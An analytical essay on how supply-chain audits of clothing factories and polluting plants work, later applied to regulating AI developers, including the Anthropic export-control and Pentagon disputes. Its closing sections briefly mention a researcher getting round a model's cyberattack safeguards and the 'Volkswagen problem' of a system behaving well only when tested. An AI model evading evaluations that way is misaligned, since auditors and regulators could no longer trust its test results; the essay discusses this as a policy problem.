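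The researchers attribute this to poor targeting. The regulator punished extreme polluters, meaning plants at five times the limit or worse, and the extra inspections didn't find any additional ones. The regulator already had a fair idea of where to find them. When it chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year, while the plants it expected to be dirtiest might get ten visits. According to the researchers' statistical model, the inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

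That last figure comes from a simulation, and the explanation is a hypothesis that fits the data. The results may also have differed because government inspectors did not always take pollution samples, while the reformed auditors had to measure everything and could lose money by getting it wrong. The 2018 paper concludes that the regulator had poor information about pollution and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. The two experiments are therefore compatible, and they suggest that a programme can double its visits and paperwork without revealing much more about the worst offenders.

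### Which auditors find more violations?

As far as the main studies show, no one has run an experiment like Gujarat's audit reform on labour audits in the clothing industry. The closest study is *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016), which compares auditors using 16,795 audits that one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. Like the Active study, it compares each factory with itself.

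The average audit found 6.5 violations. These are the estimated differences:

| Feature of the audit | Change in violations reported |
|---|---|
| The supplier or its agent pays, instead of the buyer | −0.6 |
| Someone on the team has audited the factory before | −0.3 |
| All-female team, compared with all-male | +0.35 |
| Mixed team, compared with all-male | nearly +0.5 |
| Each extra training course taken by the best-trained auditor | +0.14 |
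| Unannounced visit | +0.2, but possibly chance |

More experienced teams also reported more violations, up to a point. A graduate degree made no clear difference.

The gender result has a plausible explanation. Auditors told Short and colleagues that most factory workers are women and most managers are men, and that the women talk more openly to female auditors. Yet none of the audit-firm managers the researchers interviewed said they considered gender when choosing a team. They mostly chose auditors by language and availability, and several preferred to send the same auditor back because it was quicker.

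A well-trained team may report more problems because it finds real ones that others miss, or because it writes down more trivial ones, so a higher count is not necessarily more accurate. Short and colleagues had no second set of measurements like the one the Gujarat researchers used to check auditors' reports. The company also did not assign auditors at random, although it assigned them by language and availability, which makes serious bias less likely.

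The effect of who pays is only about 8%, which is surprisingly small given the Gujarat results. Paying for an auditor may matter less than choosing one. In these data, the buyer nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so a factory that paid for its audit could rarely choose a more lenient firm. The data also come from a single company, and any auditors who sold reports outright would probably have worked elsewhere. Audits may also miss much the same things whoever pays, because the factory has hidden them.

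### What factories hide from honest auditors

A factory can keep one set of pay and hours records for the auditor and another for its own use. It can also coach workers on what to say, or send part of an order to a workshop the auditor will never visit. Such deception is common enough that auditors learn to detect it. Short and colleagues mention that the auditing company ran courses on spotting manipulated payrolls, and that experienced auditors learn to tell whether a factory employs children even when none are there on the day.

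It is hard to say how often factories deceive auditors, because audit reports record only the deception that auditors detect. Amengual and Distelhorst list the most serious violations that auditors recorded at Gap's suppliers. A lack of transparency in documents came up 5% of the time, problems with access to the site, workers or records 3%, and unauthorised subcontracting 2%.

Subcontracting is an especially difficult problem because it can affect even a buyer who does everything right. Plambeck and Taylor (2015), in *Supplier Evasion of a Buyer's Audit*, point out that even if a buyer pays to bring a factory up to standard, the factory may pass some of the order to a subcontractor the buyer has not approved. The buyer could then have an accurate audit of the factory and still know little about who made the clothes.

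### Ali Enterprises

On 11 September 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi killed more than 250 people. Three weeks earlier, the factory had received an SA8000 certificate, one of the most respected in the industry. Walsh and Greenhouse reported in *Inspectors Certified Pakistani Factory as Safe Before Disaster* (2012) that the certificate covered nine areas, including health and safety.

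Whatever started the fire, the state of the building made it much deadlier. According to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Time Line of the Ali Enterprises Case*, which summarises a federal report, there were no fire alarms, both second-floor exits were permanently locked, and grilles covered the windows. The factory had also illegally added a wooden mezzanine, which burned quickly and blocked the stairs.

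Social Accountability International, an American non-profit, owns the SA8000 standard but does not inspect factories. A related body accredits the firms that do. One of these, the Italian company RINA, issued the certificate on 20 August, as Social Accountability International's *Q & A* (2012) confirms. But according to the campaigners, RINA's own staff never went to the factory. RINA had subcontracted the audit to a Pakistani firm that had no accreditation for SA8000 and was known for approving an unusually high share of the factories it audited.

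The factory seems to have deceived its auditors as well. Survivors said managers had told them to lie about their working conditions or lose their jobs. One worker told Clean Clothes Campaign that the factory put up fire extinguishers only on the days auditors came. How much this deception mattered is unclear, since an auditor who tried the doors on the second floor should have noticed that they did not open. RINA stood by its report and said photographs showed emergency exits and evacuation plans.

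The factory's main known customer was KiK, a German discount retailer, which campaigners say bought about 90% of its output. In a statement quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Factory Fire in Karachi*, KiK said an independent firm had audited the factory four times, until no fire-safety problems remained. The last audit was in December 2011.

If KiK's account is right, auditors found fewer violations at the factory on each visit until they found none. The factory may have made repairs and then let them lapse, or it may have staged them for each visit. Either way, a buyer who judged progress by the audit scores would have considered this supplier a success.

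RINA suspended its SA8000 work in Pakistan after the fire, and Social Accountability International later said its board had banned subcontracted audits there. The factory owners' lawyer used the certificate in their defence. A false pass can therefore do more harm than no audit, because the people responsible can cite it to defend themselves.

### Do penalties teach factories to cheat?

Critics of penalties argue that a factory threatened with the loss of a customer will put its effort into fooling the auditor. The invented factory would do this if the threat were strong enough and cheating cost less than honest repairs. Suppose repairs cost $100,000, while forging the records and coaching the workers costs $40,000, including the risk of getting caught. If the threat is weak and the expected loss is $25,000, the factory does nothing. If the threat is strong and the expected loss is $200,000,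 it cheats. An even stronger threat wouldn't change that. To get the repairs made, the buyer has to make cheating cost more than $100,000, for instance with better auditors, surprise visits or a severe penalty for false records.

The answer depends on the violation. A factory can easily forge a timesheet, but missing machine guards are harder to hide, at least if the manager does not know when the auditor is coming. The same threat could therefore lead a factory to install the guards but falsify its overtime records.

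The audit reform in Gujarat provides some evidence against the pessimistic view. Plants there faced severe penalties and had a strong incentive to cheat, but the reform made false reports harder to buy. Pollution fell in a survey that the researchers ran separately from the audits, so the improvement was not just in what auditors reported. This result may not carry over to labor audits, because laboratories can measure chemicals in wastewater but no instrument can measure whether a supervisor threatened someone for refusing overtime.

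The best available check for labour standards comes from Gap's suppliers, where failing factories also improved in Better Work's unannounced audits. It is a better test of whether Gap's auditors were honest than of whether the factories were. Better Work's findings also determined the grade Gap gave those factories, so a manager who wanted to keep Gap's orders had just as much reason to hide violations from Better Work's officials as from Gap's own staff.

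The types of violation that factories corrected do not establish whether better grades reflect real improvement. A clear exit is fairly hard to fake on a surprise visit, but auditors check benefits and overtime pay largely through records, which are easier to falsify. The most serious violations, which include hidden documents, also fell, but this could mean either that factories were hiding less or that they had become better at avoiding detection.

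Deception probably doesn't explain the whole jump in scores. Factories already had some reason to please Gap before 2016, and for cheating alone to produce the jump, those that narrowly failed would have had to get much better at it within a year while facing experienced inspectors. My best guess is that factories both made real repairs and got better at hiding problems, but we can't tell from the data how much each contributed.

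A surprise inspection whose result the buyer never sees would be a more convincing check, like the ones the colleges made at plants under Gujarat's old system. Interviews with workers away from the factory would also help, if managers could not find out who had talked. Records that a buyer collects for other purposes can be useful too, as when Active's quality inspection records contradicted a supplier's timesheets.

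## What improves factories besides one buyer's threat to leave?

Nike's suppliers treated their workers better after Nike taught them a new way to run production, and factories in Bangladesh became somewhat safer when 29 buyers jointly enforced a safety law. Both programmes offered much more than Gap's extra help after a failed audit, and the Bangladesh programme also included a penalty. Laws that block goods at the border can cost a firm more than most single buyers can, but there is little evidence yet that they help workers.

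### Nike teaches its suppliers lean manufacturing

In an ordinary clothing factory, separate groups sew, iron and pack, and half-finished garments pile up between them. Lean manufacturing, which Nike adapted from Toyota, joins these steps into one line and keeps stocks small. Workers check their own output and signal problems to the whole team, which may stop the line. Nike wanted suppliers that adopted this system to deliver faster and with fewer defects. It did not train them in labour standards or hold them to higher ones than its other suppliers.

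In *Does Lean Improve Labor Standards?* (2017), Distelhorst, Hainmueller and Locke tested whether labour standards improved anyway. Factories paid tuition to send managers to a centre in Sri Lanka for eight weeks of training. They then rebuilt one production line as a pilot and extended the lean system from there. Nike's staff certified each line against eight requirements. By mid-2013, about a fifth of the factories in the study had at least one certified line.

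The data cover more than 300 factories in 11 countries between 2009 and 2013. Nike graded each factory from A to D in two audits, one for labour and one for health, safety and the environment. A labour grade of C or D meant a serious violation, such as failing to pay the legal minimum wage. The researchers used a difference-in-differences design, comparing factories that adopted lean with those that had not.

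Adopting lean manufacturing made a factory 15 percentage points less likely to get a labour grade of C or D, compared with a rate of about 41% among factories without lean lines. The standard error is 7 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from about 1 to 29 points. The improvement built up slowly and became statistically clear only 18 months after certification. In the two years before certification, the two groups' trends did not clearly differ.

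Distelhorst and colleagues report no effect on health and safety, but their estimate was a 10-point improvement with a standard error of 6, which is compatible with no effect or with one as large as the effect on labour grades. Some safety repairs, such as adding a fire exit, also take longer than changing how a factory pays people.

### Why would a production system raise labour standards?

Lean manufacturing may give managers a selfish reason to treat workers properly. A worker who can inspect garments and spot problems takes longer to train and costs more to replace, so it makes sense to pay the correct wage and allow a weekly day off. In 442 audits, Distelhorst and colleagues found that accurate pay, a weekly day off and legal benefits were among the items that best predicted a labour grade.

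Better planning could also have reduced overtime. But if that kind of competence were the main cause, we would also expect clearer emergency exits and better chemical storage. The researchers therefore lean towards the first explanation, though the imprecise safety estimate makes the argument rather weak.

The condition for when repairs pay needs one more term to include this. If $b$ is what the factory gains from the repairs themselves, they pay when

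$$f \times t \times V + b > c$$

Suppose paying workers correctly costs the invented factory $100,000 but saves it $120,000 in recruitment and training. It will then pay correctly even if $t$ is zero and the buyer never drops anyone. Ordinary advice on compliance mostly lowers the cost $c$, whereas lean manufacturing also seems to raise the benefit $b$. The best argument for cooperation is probably that a factory that profits from an improvement has a reason to keep it after the buyer stops checking.

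The result has some weaknesses. Nike invited large, long-standing suppliers whose leaders seemed committed. Another change at the same time could explain part of the improvement, as in the study of the sourcing agent. Allowing each country its own trend reduced the estimated improvement from 0.29 of a grade to 0.21, which is borderline statistically significant.

The effect also varied a lot by country. Labour grades improved by more than half a grade in India, Malaysia and Thailand, though only three factories in India had adopted lean. In China, which had nearly half the factories, the 16 adopters showed no improvement. Several had converted only a small part of their production. Distelhorst and colleagues also suggest that lean depends on workers being able to speak up, which the official Chinese union does little to support.

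### Twenty-nine buyers enforce a safety law

After Rana Plaza, Bangladesh required factories with at least 50 workers to have a safety committee made up equally of workers and managers. The committee must meet and assess the factory's risks every quarter. Factory owners resisted the law because they saw it as a step towards collective bargaining, and the government barely enforced it. The Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, a coalition of 29 mostly North American buyers including Walmart, Target and Gap, committed to enforcing it instead.

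Boudreau (2024), in *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*, measured the effect with a randomised trial in 84 factories employing nearly 92,000 people. The Alliance started its programme immediately in 41 randomly chosen factories and made the other 43 wait until the study ended. Nearly all the factories already had a committee on paper, but in about a quarter of them it had met only once or not at all.

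The programme began with two days of training for two workers and two managers. The committee then wrote a schedule of everything the law required, and for six months the factory had to send the Alliance evidence within a few days of each activity. The Alliance checked by phone, email and visits, some of them unannounced. A factory that repeatedly sent nothing moved closer to suspension, which meant losing all 29 buyers.

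Managers had good reason to believe this. According to Boudreau, the Alliance suspended 179 factories in five and a half years, and its members bought from only 600 to 700 factories. It suspended three factories during the trial for failing to repair their buildings.

These are the effects about five months after the first visit:

| Outcome | Effect of the programme |
|---|---|
| Compliance with the committee law | 0.22 standard deviations higher |
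| Index of safety conditions and awareness | 0.16 standard deviations higher |
| Share of workers visiting the factory clinic | 15–16% lower |
| Injuries in the official register | Slightly higher, mostly minor ones |
| Job satisfaction | Slightly lower |
| Wages and employment | No detectable change |

The safety gain was measured mainly with a checklist that an outside assessor completed on the factory floor, so it does not depend on what managers reported. The clinic figure comes from the 62 factories with usable records. In a factory of 1,200 workers, it would mean roughly 11 visits a day instead of 13. The rise in registered injuries may reflect more reporting rather than more injuries, because a working committee encourages people to report minor injuries they would otherwise not mention.

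At the final visit, some months after close monitoring had ended, the factories still complied better with the law. They still scored higher on safety, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. The effect on job satisfaction had turned positive, though it was clear only in the better-managed factories.

### What the trial shows about threats and competence

The trial tested training, monitoring and the risk of suspension together. The factories that had to wait for this program could also lose all 29 buyers if they neglected their building repairs. The results therefore show what happens when buyers who can credibly threaten to leave focus on a particular law, but not whether the training would have worked without that threat.

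An early draft of Boudreau's *Multinational enforcement of labor law* (2021) gives some indirect evidence on this. A factory that expects no penalty for poor safety can satisfy its buyers with easy paperwork, such as a list of committee members. The factories in the trial instead improved on more demanding tasks, such as assessing risks, but stopped well short of full compliance. Boudreau interprets this to mean that the buyers' penalties were real but fairly small.

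The improvements were much larger in factories that were better managed at the start. In the worse-managed factories, safety did not improve and workers became less satisfied, perhaps because the programme raised hopes that their managers did not meet. Each half of the sample contains only about 40 factories, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But the pattern resembles the result in Cambodia, where the worst factories did not respond to publicity. A manager who does not know how to run a safety committee may need help before a threat can have any effect.

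### Announced audits and trained auditors

Factories may improve more when auditors give advance notice than when they arrive by surprise. *Improving Working Conditions in Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2020) analysed thousands of audits by a large auditing company and found that suppliers improved more when audits were announced and when auditors were highly trained, especially when both were true.

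A draft of the study, Hugill, Short and Toffel's *Beyond Symbolic Responses to Private Politics* (2016), gives the size of these effects in 8,677 audits of 4,940 suppliers. The average number of violations fell from 7.2 at one audit to 5.6 at the next, a decline of 22%. The decline was about 23% if the first audit was announced and 19% if it was unannounced, a difference of about 0.3 violations. If the best-trained auditor on the team had taken about 13 courses instead of 7, the decline was roughly 3 percentage points larger, but extra training made little difference when the audit was unannounced.

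Hugill and colleagues treat advance notice as a sign of trust, which suppliers respond to by making an effort. A manager who is not defensive may also listen more carefully to an auditor's advice. This is plausible, but whether an audit was announced is a crude measure of cooperation. Buyers who give notice may differ from other buyers in many ways, and the company did not assign surprise visits at random.

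A well-trained auditor who explains what is wrong also teaches the factory what auditors look for. In the published article, announced audits led to more improvement in health and safety practices but not in child labour, possibly because a factory with advance notice can keep children away on the day of the audit. The first audit would then record few violations, and later audits could show little improvement.

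External pressure seems to matter more than cooperation. In the draft, violations fell by about 33% in a country like the Philippines, which has a freer press and more campaign groups for its size, compared with 22% in a country like Vietnam. Countries differ in many other ways, but this estimated difference is much larger than the one for announced audits.

Short and Toffel, in *Manage the Suppliers That Could Harm Your Brand*, recommend unannounced audits to get an accurate picture of a factory, but list pre-announced audits among the predictors of improvement. A buyer therefore has to decide what each visit is for. The simplest compromise would be to announce the visits where staff give advice and leave the graded ones unannounced.

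### Why did Gap's help achieve so little?

Before mid-2016, failing Gap's audit brought extra help but no detectable improvement. That does not contradict the studies above, because the programmes were very different:

| Programme | What factories received | Which factories | What backed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap before mid-2016 | More help with the corrective action plan | Any that failed an audit | Very little, since Gap hardly ever dropped a factory over labour conditions |
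| Nike's lean programme | Eight weeks of training for managers and rebuilt production lines | Large, long-term suppliers with committed leaders | Gains in production, alongside Nike's usual audits |
| The Alliance's committee programme | Two days of training and six months of close checks | Suppliers that already had a committee on paper | Possible suspension by 29 buyers |

Gap's failing factories probably received far less help than Nike's lean factories. The Gap study also compared the failing factories with passing ones that got some help themselves, so it could easily have missed a small benefit. In the Nike study, most of the comparison factories had no lean training.

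The factories also differed. Nike picked suppliers that seemed willing to change, and every one it invited accepted. Gap gave extra help to factories because they had failed, whether or not their managers wanted it. Nike's training might have worked much less well in Gap's failing factories.

Help seems to work when it makes better conditions pay for themselves or when someone who controls orders checks that the factory uses the help. Gap's help before 2016 mostly lacked both features. The evidence that help works without a penalty comes mostly from Nike, where the factories were not chosen at random, so it is weaker than the evidence that a threat changed behaviour at Gap.

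### Should the buyer sign a contract?

All these programmes try to change the supplier. *Buyer Power, Pricing Practices, and Labor Outcomes in Global Supply Chains* (Anner, Bair and Blasi, 2012) argues that this ignores the main cause of violations, the low prices buyers pay. After adjusting for inflation, the price of a square metre of clothing imported into the United States fell by 48% between 1989 and 2010. Over the same period, the average score for workers' rights in the 20 largest exporting countries fell from 1.33 to 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 2.

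Two trends over the same two decades are weak evidence that one caused the other. But low prices are a plausible obstacle to repairs, and Anner and colleagues describe how American unions once dealt with low prices directly. For much of the twentieth century, the union for women's clothing workers signed "jobbers agreements" with the companies that commissioned the sewing. These agreements required the companies to pay contractors a fair price, limited their freedom to switch contractors, and made them liable for some of the workers' labour costs.

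The Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, which mainly European buyers signed with unions after Rana Plaza, applies a similar idea to safety. It works like this:

1. Brands sign a contract with two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI. The unions can take a brand that breaks it to binding arbitration.
2. Engineers who work for neither the brand nor the factory inspect the building's structure, fire safety and wiring. They now inspect boilers too.
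3. The programme publishes each factory's corrective action plan and its progress.
4. The factory makes the repairs by set deadlines, and its buyers must make sure that it can afford them, for example by paying more or arranging a loan.
5. If the factory refuses, it gets a series of warnings. After that, every brand in the agreement must stop buying from it.

The programme also trains safety committees and runs a complaints system for workers.

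Boudreau notes that the arbitration clause was a large part of why several American retailers refused to sign and formed the Alliance instead. The unions used the clause in 2016 to bring cases against two brands over slow repairs at their suppliers. Both brands settled, one for $2.3 million.

The Accord changes almost every term in the formula at once. If ten of the small buyers in the earlier example have to leave together, the factory could lose $1 million instead of $100,000. Help with the cost lowers $c$. The contract should also raise $t$, because a brand that is short of jackets cannot quietly keep ordering from an excluded factory, the way Active kept ordering from Factory 2.

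### Has the Accord made factories safer?

Factories under the Accord have made many repairs. By the end of August 2026, the Bangladesh programme covered 1,759 factories with 2.8 million workers, according to TexTalks' *International Accord reaches 300 brands as Pakistan safety programme expands*. More than 76,000 inspections had found almost 294,000 problems, about 167 per factory, and average progress on repairs was 81%.

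The average does not show whether the remaining work is to fix a loose cable or a weak column. After an explosion and fire at a factory in Ashulia, near Dhaka, the International Accord's *Statement on Ashulia Factory Explosion and Fire* acknowledged that hundreds of factories still had not finished their repairs. People were therefore still working in unsafe buildings more than 13 years after Rana Plaza.

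It is hard to say how many of the repairs the Accord caused, because Bangladesh changed its labour law in the same year and the Alliance started its own inspections soon afterwards. The two coalitions together covered 60–70% of the country's clothing industry. The remaining factories came under a weaker government programme, but they differed in too many ways to make a fair comparison group. Boudreau's trial provides better causal evidence, but it covers only safety committees under the Alliance.

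We also can't tell how much the binding contract adds. The Alliance had no unions and no binding arbitration, yet it suspended factories and improved their compliance. This suggests that joint action by buyers can improve factories considerably on its own. A contract may matter more later, once the publicity has faded and brands want to stop paying for inspections.

The RMG Sustainability Council has run the programme in Bangladesh since 2020. Its board includes factory owners, brands and unions. Campaigners worried that a successor to the original agreement would drop the brands' legal liability, but the 2021 version kept it (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Campaigners and labour activists celebrate new Accord on health & safety*, 2021). By September 2026, 300 brands had signed the international agreement, the most so far (International Accord, 2026). The Bangladesh Safety Agreement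 expires on 31 December 2026, and the brands and unions were still preparing to negotiate a new one.

A similar agreement took effect in Pakistan in 2023, more than ten years after the Ali Enterprises fire. Such contracts bind only the brands that sign them, and only until they expire. According to IndustriALL, more than 100 brands had renewed the Pakistan agreement by early 2026, but four, including Hugo Boss and the Polish group LPP, said they would not. Campaigners complained that inspectors had found lockable gates on exit routes at suppliers to both companies, and that the published repair plans still listed the gates as unresolved (FashionUnited, *Hugo Boss and LPP urged to rejoin Pakistan Accord*).

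### When customs rejects the audit

A government can penalise a company whether or not it has signed an agreement. The strictest current example is the American Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, in force since June 2022. It presumes that anything made wholly or partly in Xinjiang, the region of China where the government has detained large numbers of Uyghurs, involves forced labour. The same presumption applies to goods from companies on an official list, wherever the goods are made.

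Customs blocks such goods unless the importer can show by "clear and convincing evidence" that they weren't made with forced labor. The importer can also show that the law doesn't apply because the goods have no connection to Xinjiang or to a listed company. For a cotton shirt, this means tracing the cotton back to the field through purchase orders, production records and shipping documents.

The American government advises that audits alone cannot establish that goods from Xinjiang are free of forced labour, since auditors there have reportedly faced detention and threats, and workers under surveillance cannot speak freely. Several auditing firms announced in 2020 that they would stop inspecting there. A certificate like the one the owners of Ali Enterprises could use in their defence would do little to help an importer bring goods from Xinjiang through an American port.

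The law has clearly imposed costs on importers. Customs has stopped thousands of shipments worth billions of dollars, and companies have good reason to buy their cotton and solar components elsewhere. There is no comparable evidence that conditions in Xinjiang have improved. A factory can sell to other countries or within China, and a manufacturer can keep one supply chain for the American market and another for everyone else. Independent researchers also cannot inspect the workplaces freely, so any effect on workers is very hard to measure.

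### Europe's laws have not started to bite

The European Union has also banned products made with forced labour, starting in December 2027. The ban covers goods from anywhere, including the EU, but has no presumption like the American one. Authorities must investigate and establish that forced labour was involved before they can order a company to withdraw a product. That protects importers from a mistaken ban, but it could make the law hard to use in places that investigators cannot visit.

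The EU's 2024 due diligence directive requires large companies to look for human rights and environmental harms in their own operations and supply chains, and to prevent or end them. A company can use outside audits as part of this work, but it remains responsible for what happens.

Amendments adopted in 2026 made the directive considerably weaker:

| | Original directive | After the amendments |
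|---|---|---|
| EU companies covered | More than 1,000 employees and €450 million turnover | More than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion turnover |
| First companies must comply | July 2027 | July 2029 |
| Civil liability | Common EU rules | Left to national law |
| Last resort with a supplier | End the relationship if necessary | Suspend it |

Fines can still reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. Suspending a supplier may harm its workers less than leaving would, and the buyer can still offer to resume orders if the supplier makes repairs. But neither European law has applied to any company yet, so any effect so far would have to come from companies preparing early.

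Laws in the producing country can reach workers more directly. Boudreau cites Harrison and Scorse (2010), who studied campaigns against Nike, Adidas and Reebok in Indonesia. The campaigns led the government to raise minimum wages, and real wages rose substantially, at some cost to firms but without a significant loss of jobs. Although the campaigns targeted foreign brands, much of the benefit to workers came through a domestic law, which also covered factories those brands did not use.

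## How does an AI developer's relation to its regulator differ from a factory's relation to its buyer?

A regulator usually has more legal power over an AI developer than a buyer has over a factory, but that power may be harder to use. A buyer can replace a factory that fails its audits. A regulator oversees only a handful of frontier AI developers, and it often belongs to a government that buys their models and does not want to fall behind other countries. Developers can therefore find a regulator's threat less believable than suppliers find Gap's, even when the regulator threatens a much larger penalty.

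### Replacing, paying and acting quickly

Gap could threaten to drop a supplier because many other factories make clothes. A regulator that bans a developer doesn't get a new one to replace it. Businesses could switch to a rival's model, so the country might tolerate a ban on one company. But if audits found the same fault in every developer's models, the regulator could hardly ban them all. The lack of replacements weakens an audit, especially when the whole industry shares a problem.

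A buyer pays its supplier, so it can reward a good factory with more orders or help with the cost of repairs. A regulator can only permit, fine or forbid, so a developer that does far better than the standard gets nothing extra. The lack of rewards probably weakens an audit only slightly, since buyers such as Active did not use orders as rewards. Buying nothing from the developer can even strengthen an audit, because the regulator has no deliveries to lose. Active, which did depend on deliveries, kept ordering from Factory 2 after auditors found falsified records there.

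A buyer can stop ordering without proving anything to a judge. A regulator normally needs a law that covers the case, evidence that a court will accept, and time for appeals. These requirements weaken an audit, because a developer may have replaced the model before the appeal ends. But legal procedure also protects developers from arbitrary penalties. The threat of a penalty works only if passing the audit is safer than failing it, and developers have more reason to believe this when they can appeal.

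Governments can act much faster when they invoke national security. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* explains that Anthropic could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) traces the decision to a tip from Amazon, where a researcher had found a way round Fable's safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Two weeks later the department let selected organisations use Mythos again. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reported on 1 July that the department had lifted the controls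 without ever explaining them.

The Commerce Department acted much faster than Gap or Active did with failing factories, even though its legal authority was unsettled and it had never before treated access to a model as an export. But when a regulator penalizes one developer without publishing a standard, other developers learn little about what they should fix.

### One rule for every developer

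A factory can often ignore one small buyer and sell to others, but a regulator can bind every developer in its territory. A developer that wants American or European customers cannot choose a more relaxed regulator for those markets.

A common rule also makes complying less costly, because a developer that delays a release to fix a fault is less likely to lose customers to a rival that skipped the same fix. Of all the differences from a single buyer, this one probably strengthens an audit the most. Its main limit is that a rule in one country does not slow down a developer that works and sells elsewhere.

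### What governments need from developers

An AI developer and its regulator depend on each other, as do a buyer and the only factory that can make a particular jacket. Governments are also customers of AI developers. In *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House*, Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) described federal agencies clamouring for Anthropic's new model only months after the White House had tried to ban the company's products.

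Governments also need the developers' knowledge. Anthropic briefed senior officials on Mythos before making it available outside the company, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues note in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that outside assessors usually see confidential information only under individually negotiated contracts, and that developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. A regulator without its own experts or rights of access may have to ask a developer for evidence against that same developer.

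A safety regulator that wanted to suspend a leading model would also face the argument that its country could fall behind. In October 2026, 17 former national security officials told an American appeals court that shutting Anthropic out of government work could limit the country's access to advanced AI while it competes with China (MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). A clothing buyer doesn't have this worry when it drops a factory.

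### The defence department against Anthropic

The officials were writing about a dispute in which the US defence department used its purchasing power to loosen a developer's limits. The department had an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million over two years. In late 2025 it asked the company to drop its restrictions on Claude and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, which it thought Claude could not carry out reliably.

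On 24 February 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, he said the department "had many other vendors to choose from" and gave them three days to agree. If they refused, he would label the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing private industry in the national interest, to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. The second threat implies that the government needs Claude, which is hard to reconcile with treating the company as too dangerous to use.

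Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

The agreement itself was a small loss. Anthropic's sales reached $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*, so even the full $200 million would have been only about 0.2% of its revenue at that rate. But Anthropic told the court that the measures as a whole could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Gap can stop buying from a factory, but it cannot forbid every company that sells to Gap from dealing with that factory.

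The California court made a similar distinction when it ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. It said the department was free to choose another vendor, but that the wider measures were an exercise of sovereign power and unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation under a different law (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). The department can therefore keep removing Claude and stop contractors from using it in defence work, though the ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reported on 18 November that the government opposed this.

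Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the department, arguing that the military cannot plan around a vendor that reserves control over lawful uses of a critical system. The argument is serious because voters can remove a government but not a software company's managers. The former officials reply that no developer can promise safe products if any safeguard the department dislikes may lead to a designation. Both could be right, and if so, a government that buys AI for war is a poor choice to enforce limits on it.

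The department managed to replace Anthropic, but slowly. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it was still completing the move in September, more than six months after Hegseth's order. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally designated the company a risk, one of his under secretaries was still negotiating and wrote to Anthropic that "we are very close here". So the government can replace one developer as a supplier, with some difficulty, but it could not replace them all.

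The dispute did not arise from a failed safety audit, so it provides little evidence of how a government would treat a bad grade. It does show that a developer may hold out against a credible threat worth billions. Anthropic seems to have thought complying would do it serious harm, since it said dropping the limits would undermine the purpose for which its founders created it. A developer that felt as strongly about releasing a model could be just as stubborn with a safety regulator.

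### Fire exits and black boxes

Anthropic regards the restrictions it trains into Claude as a safety measure, but the majority of the appeal judges cited them as a reason to consider the company a risk. They reasoned that Anthropic might design a model to refuse tasks that the department thought it had paid for. In their view, the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it," as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

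Factory auditors have fewer disputes of this kind. Most of the more than 700 violations on Gap's list are easy to state, and nobody disputes that clear fire exits make a factory safer. An auditor can also see whether an exit is blocked. By contrast, at the hearing of Anthropic's appeal, one judge called the company's model "a fundamental black box" and another worried that it was "still unpredictable" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

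AI audits also go out of date faster. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, as developers adjust the model or its surrounding software and people find new uses for the system. They propose automatic monitoring between full audits, and conclusions that lapse when the facts behind them change.

Their paper sorts AI audits into four levels of assurance. The lowest level is the best current practice and relies heavily on what the developer tells the auditor. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, discuss deception as the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose engines ran cleanly only when they detected an emissions test. Factories do something similar when they coach workers before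 an audit.

The California court's order describes a deployed Claude model as static, so Anthropic has to train a new model to replace it. An auditor with access could therefore put thousands of questions to an exact copy of the model that customers use, whereas nobody can rerun a day at a factory. This advantage makes some faults easier to prove, but someone would still have to decide which answers should count as a fail, and the tests would not show how the model will behave in situations that nobody thought to test.

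On balance, AI audits are weaker because of what auditors can measure. Gap had a pass mark, so it could tell a supplier to pass the next audit. A regulator that wanted to punish an AI developer for a contested score would have to defend the score in court.

### Penalties too large to use

A regulator that can only ban a developer may get less cooperation than one that can also impose small fines. Ayres and Braithwaite's 1992 book *Responsive Regulation* makes this argument about regulators in general. If the only penalty would close an important company, officials will use it only in extreme cases, and the company knows this.

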